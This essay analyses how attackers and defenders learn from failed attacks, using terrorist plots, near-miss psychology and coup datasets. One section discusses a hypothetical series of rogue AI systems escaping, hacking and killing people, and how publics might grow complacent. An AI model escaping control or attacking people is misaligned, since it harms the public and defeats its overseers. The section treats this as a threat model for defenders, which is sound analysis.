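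The IRA improved its home-made mortars by learning from their failures. When the security forces in Northern Ireland fortified their bases, the IRA's usual weapons became less effective, so it started making mortars in local workshops. Early models threw their shells far off course, sometimes into homes and schools, or exploded in the tube and killed the men firing them. The IRA's engineers watched how each model performed, changed the design and tried again. In 1985 a mortar attack on the police station at Newry killed nine officers.

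The IRA did not improve steadily after that. The shells it fired at Downing Street killed nobody, and none of those it fired at Heathrow airport in 1994 exploded. But its engineers could see roughly what had gone wrong, which was a big advantage, because attackers who can't explain a failure may repeat it. Narodnaya Volya never found out why its mine at Alexandrovsk didn't explode, and Aum kept spraying material that was probably harmless.

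RAND's researchers chose groups that had learned successfully, because those groups worried them most. They counted a change as learning only if it was intentional and helped the group. Their cases therefore show how attackers learn, but not how often. They admit that it is hard to find out what happens inside a group, such as how its members interpret a failure.

The political scientist Michael Kenney is more doubtful that attackers acquire skills easily. His *From Pablo to Osama* compares Colombian drug traffickers and terrorist networks with the agencies that pursue them, partly through interviews with former traffickers, and describes how both sides keep adapting to each other. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, he distinguishes *techne* from *mētis*. *Techne* is technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and can be taught through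 manuals or classes, while *mētis* is practical skill that people develop gradually by doing the work. Bombers need both. *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) accordingly disputes the common view that terrorists can train online without camps or practical experience.

If Kenney is right, a failed attack may be valuable to the attackers as practice. But practising also causes accidents, like the apartment fire in Manila, and Kenney suggests that the police may be able to exploit terrorists' inexperience. Practical skill also belongs to particular people, so a group can lose it when the police arrest those people. A general idea is much easier to pass on. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed could tell bin Laden in one conversation what he had concluded from the 1993 bombing, but he couldn't have taught him to build Yousef's bomb that way.

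### Do attacks speed up because attackers learn?

If attackers learn from experience, they might attack more often as time goes on. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported in *Science* that the time between a group's first fatal attacks was a good indicator of its later pace. They set out the formula in a preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011):

τₙ = τ₁ · n⁻ᵇ

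In the main data, τ₁ is the number of days between the first two days on which insurgents in one province killed coalition soldiers. The nth such gap is τₙ, and b measures how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days, the tenth is about 32 days when b is 0.5, 10 days when b is 1, and still 100 days when b is 0.

Across the Afghan provinces, the team found that b was close to 0.91 · log₁₀τ₁ − 1.25, which would let an analyst predict the later pace from the first gap alone. For a first gap of 100 days, b is 0.57, so the tenth gap should be about 27 days. The team explained the pattern with the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. The insurgents try to get ahead of the army, and the army tries to catch up. If the insurgents' lead changes randomly, like a series of coin tosses, its typical size grows with the square root of n. If a bigger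 lead also produces proportionally more fatal days, b is 0.5, roughly the middle of the values the team found.

Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* compared the pattern to a learning curve, and Johnson said in WYSO's *Math Can Predict Insurgent Attacks, Physicist Says* (2011) that the insurgents were "getting better". But a few weeks later, in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, Johnson (2011) denied that the results depended on learning. The gaps could also shrink because there were more insurgents, there were fewer soldiers, or the army did something differently. He is right that the formula fits all of these explanations, but that means we can't use it to tell whether the insurgents learned anything.

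The choice of data makes this problem worse. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on a political science blog, points out that Johnson and his colleagues counted 440 fatal attacks with home-made bombs in Afghanistan, while at least 21,000 bombs had exploded or been found there. The post also criticises them for ignoring civilians, whose support both sides were competing for, and for hardly testing rival explanations. They had left out attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day, which would have made every gap about one day long. That is sensible for predicting deaths, but the excluded attacks include most of the failures, which are needed to study whether insurgents learn from failure. If 2% of bombs kill a soldier and the insurgents plant twice as many, the gap between fatal attacks halves even though the insurgents have become no better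 at killing soldiers.

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied 910 groups active between 1968 and 2008 and found a similar acceleration in attacks, including those that killed nobody. The median gap was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days by the twelfth and 21 days by the twenty-fifth. They attribute this mainly to growth. An attack attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks at the same time, so the group attacks more often even if each cell works no faster. Larger groups did have shorter gaps, although the estimates of size were very rough. Johnson objects that nobody has reliable figures for the number of insurgents in each province, so the growth explanation is also hard to check in Afghanistan.

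Clauset and Gleditsch found no sign that attacks became deadlier with experience. A group's first deadly attack killed an average of 6.7 people, compared with 5.1 for deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 earlier attacks. Experienced groups killed more people overall because they attacked more often. This is evidence against the idea that attackers steadily learn to cause more harm, but it should do little to reassure a defender worried about one terrible attack, because a new group was just as likely to carry it out.

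Only 23% of the groups got beyond ten attacks, so the later figures come from a surviving minority that may have been faster from the beginning. Groups that reached a twelfth attack typically took 4.4 years to do so, which gave defenders time to learn too. Clauset and Gleditsch also doubted that anyone could automate terrorism, because somebody has to plan each attack. They thought even cyberterrorism would probably still need human planners unless general artificial intelligence advanced.

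*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) compares terrorist groups with scientists applying for grants and entrepreneurs starting companies. Those who eventually succeeded tended to make their attempts at shorter and shorter intervals, while the others kept failing without much improvement. The two kinds were hard to tell apart at the first failure but differed by the second. The study counts a terrorist attack without casualties as a failure. That is a doubtful measure for a group like the IRA, which often telephoned a warning before its bombs went off. Still, the results suggest that some attackers learn a lot from failure and others hardly anything.

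### Why might defenders learn less?

A defender who survives an attack can easily count that as a success, and organisations are bad at learning from success. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied this with rocket launches, where it is usually obvious whether an attempt has failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. In their logistic regression, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

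Two space shuttle flights illustrate the difference. In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis and did some damage, but the mission went well and NASA barely investigated. In January 2003, foam struck Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

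After a botched attack, the defender is in much the same position as NASA after the Atlantis flight, while the attacker knows it has failed. If both behave like launch organisations, the attacker will learn more and remember it longer. This is a good argument for the IRA's side. But defenders can change their defences after an attack, so the attacker's lesson may no longer apply, whereas the laws of physics stay the same from one rocket launch to the next. The launch organisations could also keep their staff. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai criticises managers who respond to a failure by firing people or replacing the whole workforce, and an attacker loses its people in the same way when the police arrest a cell.

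### Why might attackers lose their lessons?

The Brighton attack on Thatcher gave the police evidence that led them to an experienced bomber and helped them foil the next plot. Patrick Magee had stayed at the hotel under a false name 24 days before the explosion and hidden the bomb behind the bath panel in his room. Detectives matched a palm print on his registration card to prints the police had taken from him years earlier. In June 1985 officers arrested him in Glasgow along with other IRA members who were planning to bomb English seaside resorts.

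The hotel card also shows what defenders gain from keeping records. A police force can store fingerprints for decades and compare them with evidence from a new crime, even if the original investigators have all retired. Attackers who write things down risk the police finding them, whether it's a list of names or a plan of the Winter Palace dining room. But records help only if somebody uses them. The New York authorities had 47 boxes of Nosair's papers but left much of the material untranslated, and the Tokyo police had samples of Aum's anthrax but didn't test them.

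Secrecy makes the later stages of learning hard for attackers. A group can't safely interview 200 members about what went wrong, and if it keeps its cells apart to limit the damage from arrests, one cell may never hear about another's mistake. Narodnaya Volya avoided this by using the same people in several plots, but then one prisoner who talked could expose them all. The IRA was large enough to have specialist engineers, and it lasted for decades. A small new group has nobody to pass lessons on to, and if the police catch its only bomb-maker, it loses what he learned.

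### The cargo plot of 2010

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the branch in Yemen that had equipped the underwear bomber, published the lessons it drew from a failed plot. In October 2010 it sent two printers containing bombs from Yemen to addresses in Chicago. After the Saudi tip-off, the authorities intercepted one in Dubai and the other at East Midlands Airport in England. The next month the group published a special issue of *Inspire*, its English-language magazine, about the plot. The cover advertised $4,200, which the group said was the cost of the whole operation.

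The writers said they had set out to get parcels past modern screening equipment and to frighten Western governments into spending billions on security, and claimed to have done both. They recommended small, cheap, frequent attacks over rare big ones, and compared this to killing an enemy with a thousand cuts.

Much of this was an attempt to present a failure as a plan. The bombs had working timers, and British police concluded that the one found in England could have exploded over the eastern United States. The group also claimed to have brought down a UPS cargo plane in Dubai that September, but investigators found no sign of a bomb and traced the crash to a fire in the cargo, which included lithium batteries.

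But the boast about screening was partly true. At East Midlands, searchers at first found no explosives in the printer, and they looked again after the authorities in Dubai discovered the other bomb. The defenders could learn from this mistake without reading *Inspire*, and they tightened the rules on freight from Yemen. From the published account, they also learned what sort of attack the group wanted its supporters to try next.

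Kenney's distinction suggests that readers of *Inspire* would gain technical knowledge without the skill to use it. This seems plausible for a bomb good enough to fool searchers, but less so for simpler ones. In 2013 the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people at the Boston Marathon with home-made bombs, and Dzhokhar told investigators that they had learned to make them from the magazine.

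The group's practical knowledge depended heavily on one man, Ibrahim al-Asiri, whom American officials suspected of building both the underwear bomb and the printer bombs. He remained free after both attacks failed. By 2012 the group had learned how to make a better underwear bomb, but it had not learned how to keep Saudi intelligence from finding out about it. It gave the bomb to a man who was secretly working for the Saudis, and he handed it over.

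### Which side gains more?

Attackers learn more from failed attacks when their skilled people stay free and can see why the attacks failed, and when the defender thinks there is nothing to explain. For years, the IRA's mortar engineers stayed free and could see why their attacks failed. Aum's scientists also stayed free but apparently misunderstood their failures, so they gained little until they turned to another weapon.

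Whether the attackers stay free after a failure probably matters most, because it limits how much they can use what they learned. In the model where the first attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group that never improves has an even chance of eventually succeeding if the defender destroys it after one in nine failures. If the group doubles its chance after each failure, the defender has to destroy it after about three in ten failures to hold it to the same odds, which is nearly three times as often but not hopeless.

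Destroying a group is harder than arresting one of its cells. Magee's arrest stopped one team, but the IRA had other teams, money and workshops, and it kept bombing England until 1997. A defender facing an organisation that can replace its losses also has to learn faster than the attacker. The defender can start by investigating failed attacks, even those that killed nobody, as thoroughly as NASA investigated the loss of Columbia.

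## Why are clumsy attackers dismissed as harmless, and when is that right?

Few defenders investigate a botched attack as thoroughly as NASA investigated the loss of Columbia, partly because the attackers often look ridiculous. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the public remembered Salameh and his deposit better than how close the attackers had come to something much worse. In experiments, people judge a decision by how it turned out and tend to count a lucky escape as a success, which helps to explain why they dismiss such attacks.

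### Judging by the result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

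The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcome, but their ratings showed they hadn't. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people and again found the bias (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Whether a bomb plot succeeds also depends partly on luck. Two bombers might use the same design, with the same chance that the detonator will work. If one bomb explodes and the other doesn't, people will probably call the first bomber a mastermind and the second a fool.

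It is not always wrong to judge by results. Baron and Hershey gave their students all the relevant information, so the outcome added nothing. They accept that a bad outcome is a reasonable clue to a bad decision when we know little else, and we usually know little about a terrorist. The question is how much weight a failure deserves. If q is the share of attackers who are unskilled, and unskilled and skilled attackers fail with probabilities u and s, the chance that an attacker who has just failed is unskilled is

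P(unskilled | failure) = q·u / [q·u + (1 − q)·s]

Suppose half of all attackers are unskilled and fail 95% of the time. If skilled attackers fail half the time, one failure raises the chance that the attacker is unskilled from 50% to 66%. But if the attack is so hard that even skilled attackers fail 90% of the time, the chance rises only to 51%. So failing at a very ambitious attack, such as toppling a skyscraper, is weak evidence of incompetence.

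### "It nearly happened" or "the system held"

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn from obvious failures but not from near misses, because managers count near misses as successes and feel safer. In one experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive on in bad weather. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and took more risks, even though the calculated risk had not changed.

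A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes disasters that did not occur from disasters that almost happened. If a tree falls beside a house in a storm, the owner may conclude that the house can survive storms, or that a slightly different wind would have put the tree through the bedroom. Owners who draw the first conclusion lower their estimate of the danger and no longer think precautions are worth the trouble.

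The researchers tested this with people deciding whether to evacuate their homes before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, or protect an oil rig from a storm. Whatever their expertise, participants took more risks when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that risk experts, like the general public, behaved less protectively after a near miss.

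Most of these decisions were about imaginary hazards, and people facing real ones don't always become complacent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed them and struck North Carolina. The researchers did not find that this false alarm made people ignore the next hurricane.

Failed terrorist attacks can be misread in the same way. Two days after the underwear bomb failed to bring down the flight to Detroit in 2009, Janet Napolitano, the US homeland security secretary, said on television that "the system worked". She meant the response after the attempt, and the next day she conceded that it had failed to keep the bomber off the plane. In *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, Dillon-Merrill, Tinsley and Shiffman found that participants largely discounted near-miss attacks and the role of luck in preventing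 casualties.

Surveys from the United Kingdom show a similar pattern. *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?* (Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard, 2022) compared people whom pollsters happened to interview before and after six attacks or plots. After the three successful attacks, people on average still perceived a higher risk up to 130 days later. After three failed plots against aircraft, in 2006, 2009 and 2010, perceived risk rose slightly and quickly returned to normal. Judging by the dates, these appear to be the liquid, underwear and printer bomb plots, any of which could have killed more people than the 2005 London bombings.

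### What exactly is incompetent?

After a bungled attack, people may conclude that the attacker is incompetent, that the attacker's whole group is incompetent, that the group's aim is impossible, or that the next attacker will do no better. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

We need to know what kind of mistake an attacker made to judge how dangerous he is. Salameh made his while trying to escape, after the bomb had exploded, so we can't learn anything about the bomb from it. Someone who can't build a working detonator is less dangerous, as long as nobody gives him one.

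To judge the group, we need to know about its most capable members, whom the police are least likely to have caught. For example, the underwear bomber was in custody, but al-Asiri was not.

Calling an attacker's aim impossible requires evidence about the task itself. The best evidence is a failure by people who seemed to have everything they needed, as in Aum's biological programme. The aim also has to be described correctly, because Aum failed with biological weapons but was still able to kill people with sarin.

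Defenders find it hardest to judge whether the next attacker will be more capable, because that depends on recruits, tools and teachers they may never have heard of. Sometimes the next attackers are less capable, like the students who plotted against Alexander III in 1887. Clauset and Gleditsch's finding that groups do not become deadlier with experience is also mildly reassuring, but it describes an average, and a single attacker like Ramzi Yousef can be far more dangerous than that.

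Sandman warns in *Interpreting Near Misses* that after a serious accident, experts and journalists look for earlier near misses and nearly always find some, but nobody catalogues the near misses that led to nothing. Similarly, many people have probably laughed at a hapless plotter and been right, but history books have little reason to mention such cases.

### Are terrorists nitwits?

In "The Case for Calling Them Nitwits," published in *The Atlantic* in 2010, Daniel Byman and Christine Fair argued that many jihadist terrorists were bunglers and that governments should publicize this. A blog post by Waldman quotes one of their examples, in which as many as six would-be suicide bombers in the Afghan province of Paktika reportedly died when a farewell embrace set off an explosive vest. Waldman agrees with them that describing terrorists as super-villains helps the terrorists. The political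 scientist John Mueller studied cases of Islamist plots against the United States after 2001 and similarly considered most of the plotters amateurish and foolish.

Kenney accepts much of this. His report for the National Institute of Justice, *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), begins with the 2007 attacks in London and Glasgow, in which a group that included doctors filled cars with gas canisters, petrol and nails but failed to cause the carnage they intended. But a sample of failures naturally contains many incompetent people, so he also looked at attacks that had succeeded, and found basic mistakes there too. He attributes "sheer sloppiness" to the bombers who killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid in 2004 and to those who killed 52 people in London in 2005. A Spanish civil guard testified that he had fined one of the Madrid bombers for a traffic offence while the man was returning from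 Asturias with explosives. One of the London bombers argued with a cashier shortly before the attack.

The September 11 hijackers were careless as well. RANE's *Terrorism and the Not So Exceptional Individual* (2012) reports that Mohamed Atta, their leader, was charged with driving with an invalid licence and missed his court hearing, so a court issued a warrant for his arrest. Two other hijackers entered the United States under their own names although they were known al-Qaeda associates, and a flight instructor called them "Dumb and Dumber".

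Both sides can therefore be right about how terrorists behave, but they differ in emphasis, and there Kenney has the better argument. Successful attackers make the same mistakes, so the mistakes alone can't rule out success. He writes that poor tradecraft is "not an excuse for underestimating the threat". But a few famous successes don't show that carelessness makes no difference. Ten careless groups might fail for every one that succeeds, and nobody in this debate has counted them properly. Kenney also says that carelessness kept the Madrid bombers from carrying out further attacks, because investigators quickly pieced the conspiracy together. Police can use such mistakes only if they take the attackers seriously.

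Ridicule may still be good propaganda. A government can mock terrorists in public to put off recruits while still investigating them seriously, as long as its own officials don't start to believe the terrorists are harmless.

### What does it cost to take bunglers seriously?

Police spent time on some American plotters who would probably have made no progress without undercover officers, and people who might have done no harm lost their freedom. Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that in the decade after September 11 the United States spent over a trillion dollars more on domestic security than it otherwise would have. Much of that spending was unrelated to clumsy attackers, but it shows how expensive widespread alarm can become.

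Public worry can also outlast the evidence for it. According to polls collected by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 58% of Americans worried just after September 11 that they or a relative might become a victim of terrorism. The figure fell to around 40% by the end of 2001 and stayed there for about 15 years. In late 2013, over 70% still thought it likely that another attack would kill large numbers of Americans in the near future.

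Alarm can even lead to deaths. A commenter on Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, gives the example of Hurricane Rita, which threatened Houston a few weeks after Katrina devastated New Orleans. Hundreds of thousands of people put themselves at greater risk by leaving, and some died during the evacuation.

A defender can't avoid both errors, so it has to compare their costs. Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds if nobody acts, L the harm it would do, r the share of the risk that a countermeasure removes, and C the cost of the countermeasure, including the burden on innocent people. The countermeasure is worthwhile if

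p · r · L > C

Suppose an investigation costs $2 million and halves the risk from a group that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the group wants to kill 10,000 people, the investigation saves five lives on average, at $400,000 each. If it wants to kill one official, the cost per life saved is $4 billion. On these figures, only the first group is worth investigating, though both are equally incompetent. Because the attackers' aim matters so much, it was a mistake to judge the 1993 bombers mainly by their competence.

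The formula is easy to abuse because anyone can claim to want to kill millions. A lone fantasist with no weapon may have a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding, not one in a thousand. Dismissing him is right if there is good evidence that he lacks the means to carry out his plan and has nobody to supply them, but not just because he has made a fool of himself.

### Would a weak AI attack lull people?

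titotal's argument that reckless AI systems will attack first has an awkward consequence. The first attack may be feeble, "perhaps laughably so", as titotal concedes, and people might conclude that there is no threat. titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were few rogue AIs, because people could hardly misread a series of stronger and stronger attacks.

In titotal's own story about such a series, people take the first escaped AIs for a new kind of malware and dismiss chatbots that try clumsily to hack bank accounts. World leaders start to regulate only after an AI kills several people to hide a secret biological factory and dozens of other AIs then go rogue. After a few quiet years, people begin to trust the developers again. Then an AI releases a virus that kills several thousand people, and governments ban most AI development. The escalating attacks eventually serve as a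 warning, but only after two periods of complacency, and only because none of them succeeds outright.

Research on near misses gives titotal some support. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, based on a field study and two experiments, finds that after a failed attack, people's sense of risk declines, and so does their sense of how close the attack came to succeeding. But worry about terrorism in general fades more slowly than worry about a particular kind of attack, and further attempts revive it.

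A simple model shows why the speed of fading matters. Suppose each failed attack raises public concern by an amount J, concern halves every h months, and attacks come every s months. After many attacks, the concern left over just before the next one is

W = J / (2^(s/h) − 1)

If concern halves every month and attacks come monthly, W equals J, so people are still fairly alert when the next attack comes. If attacks come once a year, W is about J/4,000, and people are almost as unprepared for each attack as they were for the first. But if concern takes a year to halve, W equals J even with yearly attacks. A series therefore keeps people alert if the attacks come quickly or if people see them as examples of one general danger. In titotal's story, people at first see a malware problem and a chatbot problem, and such specific worries would fade fast.

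Each stronger attack would raise concern by more than the one before, which supports titotal's case. However, the same study finds that people judge a near miss against reference points such as earlier attempts. In a rising series, the obvious reference point is the previous attack. If AI systems killed one person in the first year and the toll doubled every year, they would kill 1,024 in the eleventh, but each year's toll would be only twice the previous year's. People might get used to each new level, especially if they had forgotten what they once considered normal.

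Some evidence suggests that people do forget this. Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed more than 900 American adults for *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*. Over 60% thought the current risk of an attack by aircraft was no higher than they remembered thinking it was before September 11, and the same was true of attacks in public places and the Boston Marathon bombing. Some may have thought better security had since reduced the risk. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that such unexpected attacks should have raised people's estimates, and if someone believes they always knew about a danger, a new attack gives them little reason to change their mind.

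titotal's reply is therefore plausible for a fast series of attacks that people recognise as related. It is weaker for a slow one, or for a short one, which is what many near-identical copies of one AI might produce. Defenders could improve the odds by measuring every incident on the same scale, such as how many safeguards the AI got past and whether the last one stopped it by design or by luck. An AI that got past one safeguard out of five last year and four this year may have done no damage either time, but it would be hard to describe the second attempt as a system that held.

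## How often do failed plotters try again, and how often do they then succeed?

The Beer Hall Putsch and the 1993 World Trade Center bombing can't show how often a failed attempt leads to a successful one, because people remember both largely for what came later. If Hitler had given up politics in prison, few people outside Bavaria would have heard of the putsch.

Suppose a historian knows of ten failed attempts, and five of them led to notorious successes. She then searches the police archives and finds another 490 failures that led to nothing.

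| | Failures | Followed by a notorious success | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the history books | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Including the forgotten ones | 500 | 5 | 1% |

She has learned nothing new about the five famous cases, but the rate has fallen from a coin toss to one in a hundred. More generally, let p be the true share of failures that lead to a success, and suppose that history remembers all of these but only a share r of the others. The rate among remembered failures is then

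p / [p + r(1 − p)]

For the historian's books, p was 1% and r was about 1%, which gives an apparent rate of 50%. If the books had included one in ten of the failures that led to nothing, the apparent rate would still have been 9%, nine times the true rate.

The remedy is to count every failure, including the unremarkable ones. This is easier for coups than for most attacks, because soldiers who try to seize a capital usually get noticed, and political scientists have been listing coups for decades.

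### What do the coup datasets count?

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. Chávez's 1992 revolt fits this definition, but Hitler's and Castro's attacks do not, because they came from outside the state. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it spares them from guessing what the plotters wanted.

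Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists and checked the entries against news reports. They rejected about 800 supposed coups, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened and another 167 in which nobody had openly challenged the leader. Most of those 167 were plots and rumours, which they exclude because the press often misses real plots and governments invent others to justify repression.

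That left 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. By October 2024 the list had grown to 491 attempts and 245 successes, still almost exactly half. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne tentatively added that day's attempt in Niger and said that larger updates would soon bring substantial revisions, so these totals may change.

The broader *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Successful coups make up 54% of the coups and attempts. Conspiracies that went beyond talk count as failed attempts too, and including all 281 lowers the success rate to 41%. Even that is probably too high, because datasets rarely include plotters who quietly gave up.

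Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced a third global dataset, Colpus, because the existing ones had too little information on who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. These details matter for second attempts, since a later attack on the government that defeated a general may come from his old friends or from his rivals. The datasets still differ in which events they include. Of the 67 events the Cline Center added in an update, 47 came from checking its list against Colpus.

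The roughly even success rate applies to attempted coups, not to discontented officers in general. Failed plotters risk prison or execution, so most wait until they expect enough of the army to join them, and the figures leave out officers who never get that far. Success rates also vary widely between countries. Between 1950 and October 2024, Syria had eight successes in 12 attempts, while Venezuela had none in 13. If each Venezuelan attempt had had an even chance, the probability of 13 failures in a row would have been about one in 8,000.

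### Does a failed coup lead to another?

The best-known study of repeated coups, *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990), covers 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Londregan and Poole found that a coup makes further coups more likely, even after accounting for the fact that poor countries have more coups. Coups might also make countries poorer, so they estimated the effects in both directions together. They found little evidence that coups slow income growth.

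Their study is about governments that a coup overthrew. A failed coup leaves the old government in power with a list of suspects, so it could have a different effect.

A public list allows a rough check. Marshall, in *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, gives the date, result and alleged leaders of each event. The count below is this report's own and has four steps:

1. Keep the successful coups and the failed attempts, and drop the entries for plots and alleged plots.
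2. Take every failure up to the end of 1999, so that each has a full five years of records after it.
3. Check whether the same country had another attempt within five years.
4. Check whether that attempt, or any other in the five years, succeeded.

In Ghana, for example, attempts failed in April 1967, May 1977, May 1979, November 1982 and June 1983. Each of the first three was followed by a successful coup within five years, with the 1967 failure followed by one after four years and nine months. The fourth was followed only by another failure, and the list has no attempts after the fifth. Ghana therefore contributes five failures, four renewed attempts and three successes.

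| | After a failed attempt | After a successful coup |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 112 | 77 |
| Another attempt within five years | 60 (54%) | 54 (70%) |
| That next attempt succeeded | 22 of the 60 (37%) | 19 of the 54 (35%) |
| Any success within five years | 29 (26%) | 28 (36%) |

Slightly more than half the failures led to another attempt, and about a quarter to a successful one. Of the 60 renewed attempts, 27 took place within a year, too soon for a government that needed two years to reform its army.

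The third row shows that the next attempt after a failure succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 41% for all 189 attempts in the table. These figures should be further apart if attackers had generally learned much more from failure than defenders, or the reverse. But different plotters may have made the next attempt, so this is weak evidence about what any one group learned.

Some of these countries had so many coups that another was likely anyway. Marshall's list includes 41 countries, a few of them only for plots or allegations. Dividing 1980 to 1999 into four five-year periods for each country gives 164 periods, and 65 of them (40%) contain at least one attempt. In the same 20 years, another attempt followed 36 of 67 failures (54%). A failed coup was therefore a sign of higher risk, but not dramatically higher. Part of the difference is because unstable countries had more of the failures.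 Togo alone had five of the 67, four of them between August and December 1991.

The Africa list wrongly places General Soglo's coup of 22 December 1965 in the Central African Republic instead of Benin, but this mistake doesn't affect the figures for failures. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, the guide to a later worldwide version, Marshall and Marshall (2016) are confident that they have every successful coup but less confident about failures. If the Africa list also misses failures, and these are mostly feeble attempts with no follow-up, the true rates after a failure are lower than 54% and 26%. If it misses failures in the middle of a series of attempts, the rates could be higher.

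Defenders seem to have fared worse after more recent failures. Index on Censorship reports Powell's count of 13 coup attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023, of which five failed. Three of those five were later followed by a successful coup in the same country. In Sudan, soldiers took power about a month after the failed attempt of September 2021. GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* notes that President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger survived a botched coup in March 2021, but his own guards detained him in the coup of July 2023. In Guinea-Bissau, an attempt failed in 2022 and another succeeded in late 2025. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) lists the latter among two coups and a foiled attempt in Africa within eight weeks. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they come from an unusually bad period. *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, published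 on allAfrica by the leader of the Colpus team, counts ten successful coups in eight African countries between 2020 and October 2025, even though coups have become rarer worldwide.

### Did the same people try again?

Everything in the table concerns repeated attempts on the same target, the government of one country. Only three people in Marshall's list are clearly named as leading both a failed attempt and a successful one within five years. Jerry Rawlings failed in Ghana on 15 May 1979 and took power on 4 June, after soldiers freed him from custody. Idriss Déby failed in Chad in April 1989 and took power with a rebel army in December 1990. Ansumane Mané failed in Guinea-Bissau in 1998 and succeeded in 1999. Robert Guéi in Ivory Coast and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone may also belong here, but the list marks their part in the failed attempts as uncertain.

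That is three to five of the 112 failures, or 3–4%, compared with 26% for the same target. The figure for individuals is a minimum, because many leaders are recorded in the list as "unspecified" and others are named only because they were accused. The five-year limit also excludes François Bozizé, one of three men named for a failed coup in the Central African Republic in 1982, who seized power there in 2003. Still, a ruler who had just survived a coup attempt was probably in more danger from officers he hadn't yet identified than from the leader he had just defeated.

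### Do purges prevent the next coup?

Rulers who survive a coup often remove such officers as well. In *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, Easton and Siverson (2018) compared how severely leaders punished people after a failed coup with how long those leaders then stayed in office. Harsher purges were associated with longer rule in authoritarian states but not in democracies. Changes in military spending did not lengthen leaders' time in office in either.

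Cameroon fits this pattern. In April 1984 members of the Republican Guard rebelled against President Paul Biya, who disbanded the guard and had most of the organisers executed or imprisoned for long terms. He stayed in power for decades, and Marshall's list, up to 2004, has two more reported plots against him but no further attempts.

It is hard to be sure that the purges kept these dictators in office. A dictator who can execute his own officers without provoking a mutiny was probably fairly secure already, while a weak one may have to pardon them. A dictator can also stay in office for a long time despite further plots, so Easton and Siverson's result doesn't show how often anyone tried again.

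Two studies suggest why a failed coup might help the ruler. Timoneda and Chin, using data on 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, find that dictators gather power into their own hands unusually fast after a failed coup. They argue that the attempt reveals who is disloyal and gives the dictator a motive and an opportunity to act. Koga, whose data on military purges cover 438 dictators, argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that any coup, failed or successful, temporarily makes it harder for the elite to organise against whoever ends up in charge. In both accounts the failed attempt is a useful warning to the ruler, though the country may be worse off.

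Countries have ended cycles of repeated coups either through purges or through negotiation. *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) describes how rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua purged their rivals from the security forces and built long-lasting dictatorships. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a return to elections. Spain after 1981 is closer to the second group, although its government also kept the ringleaders in prison.

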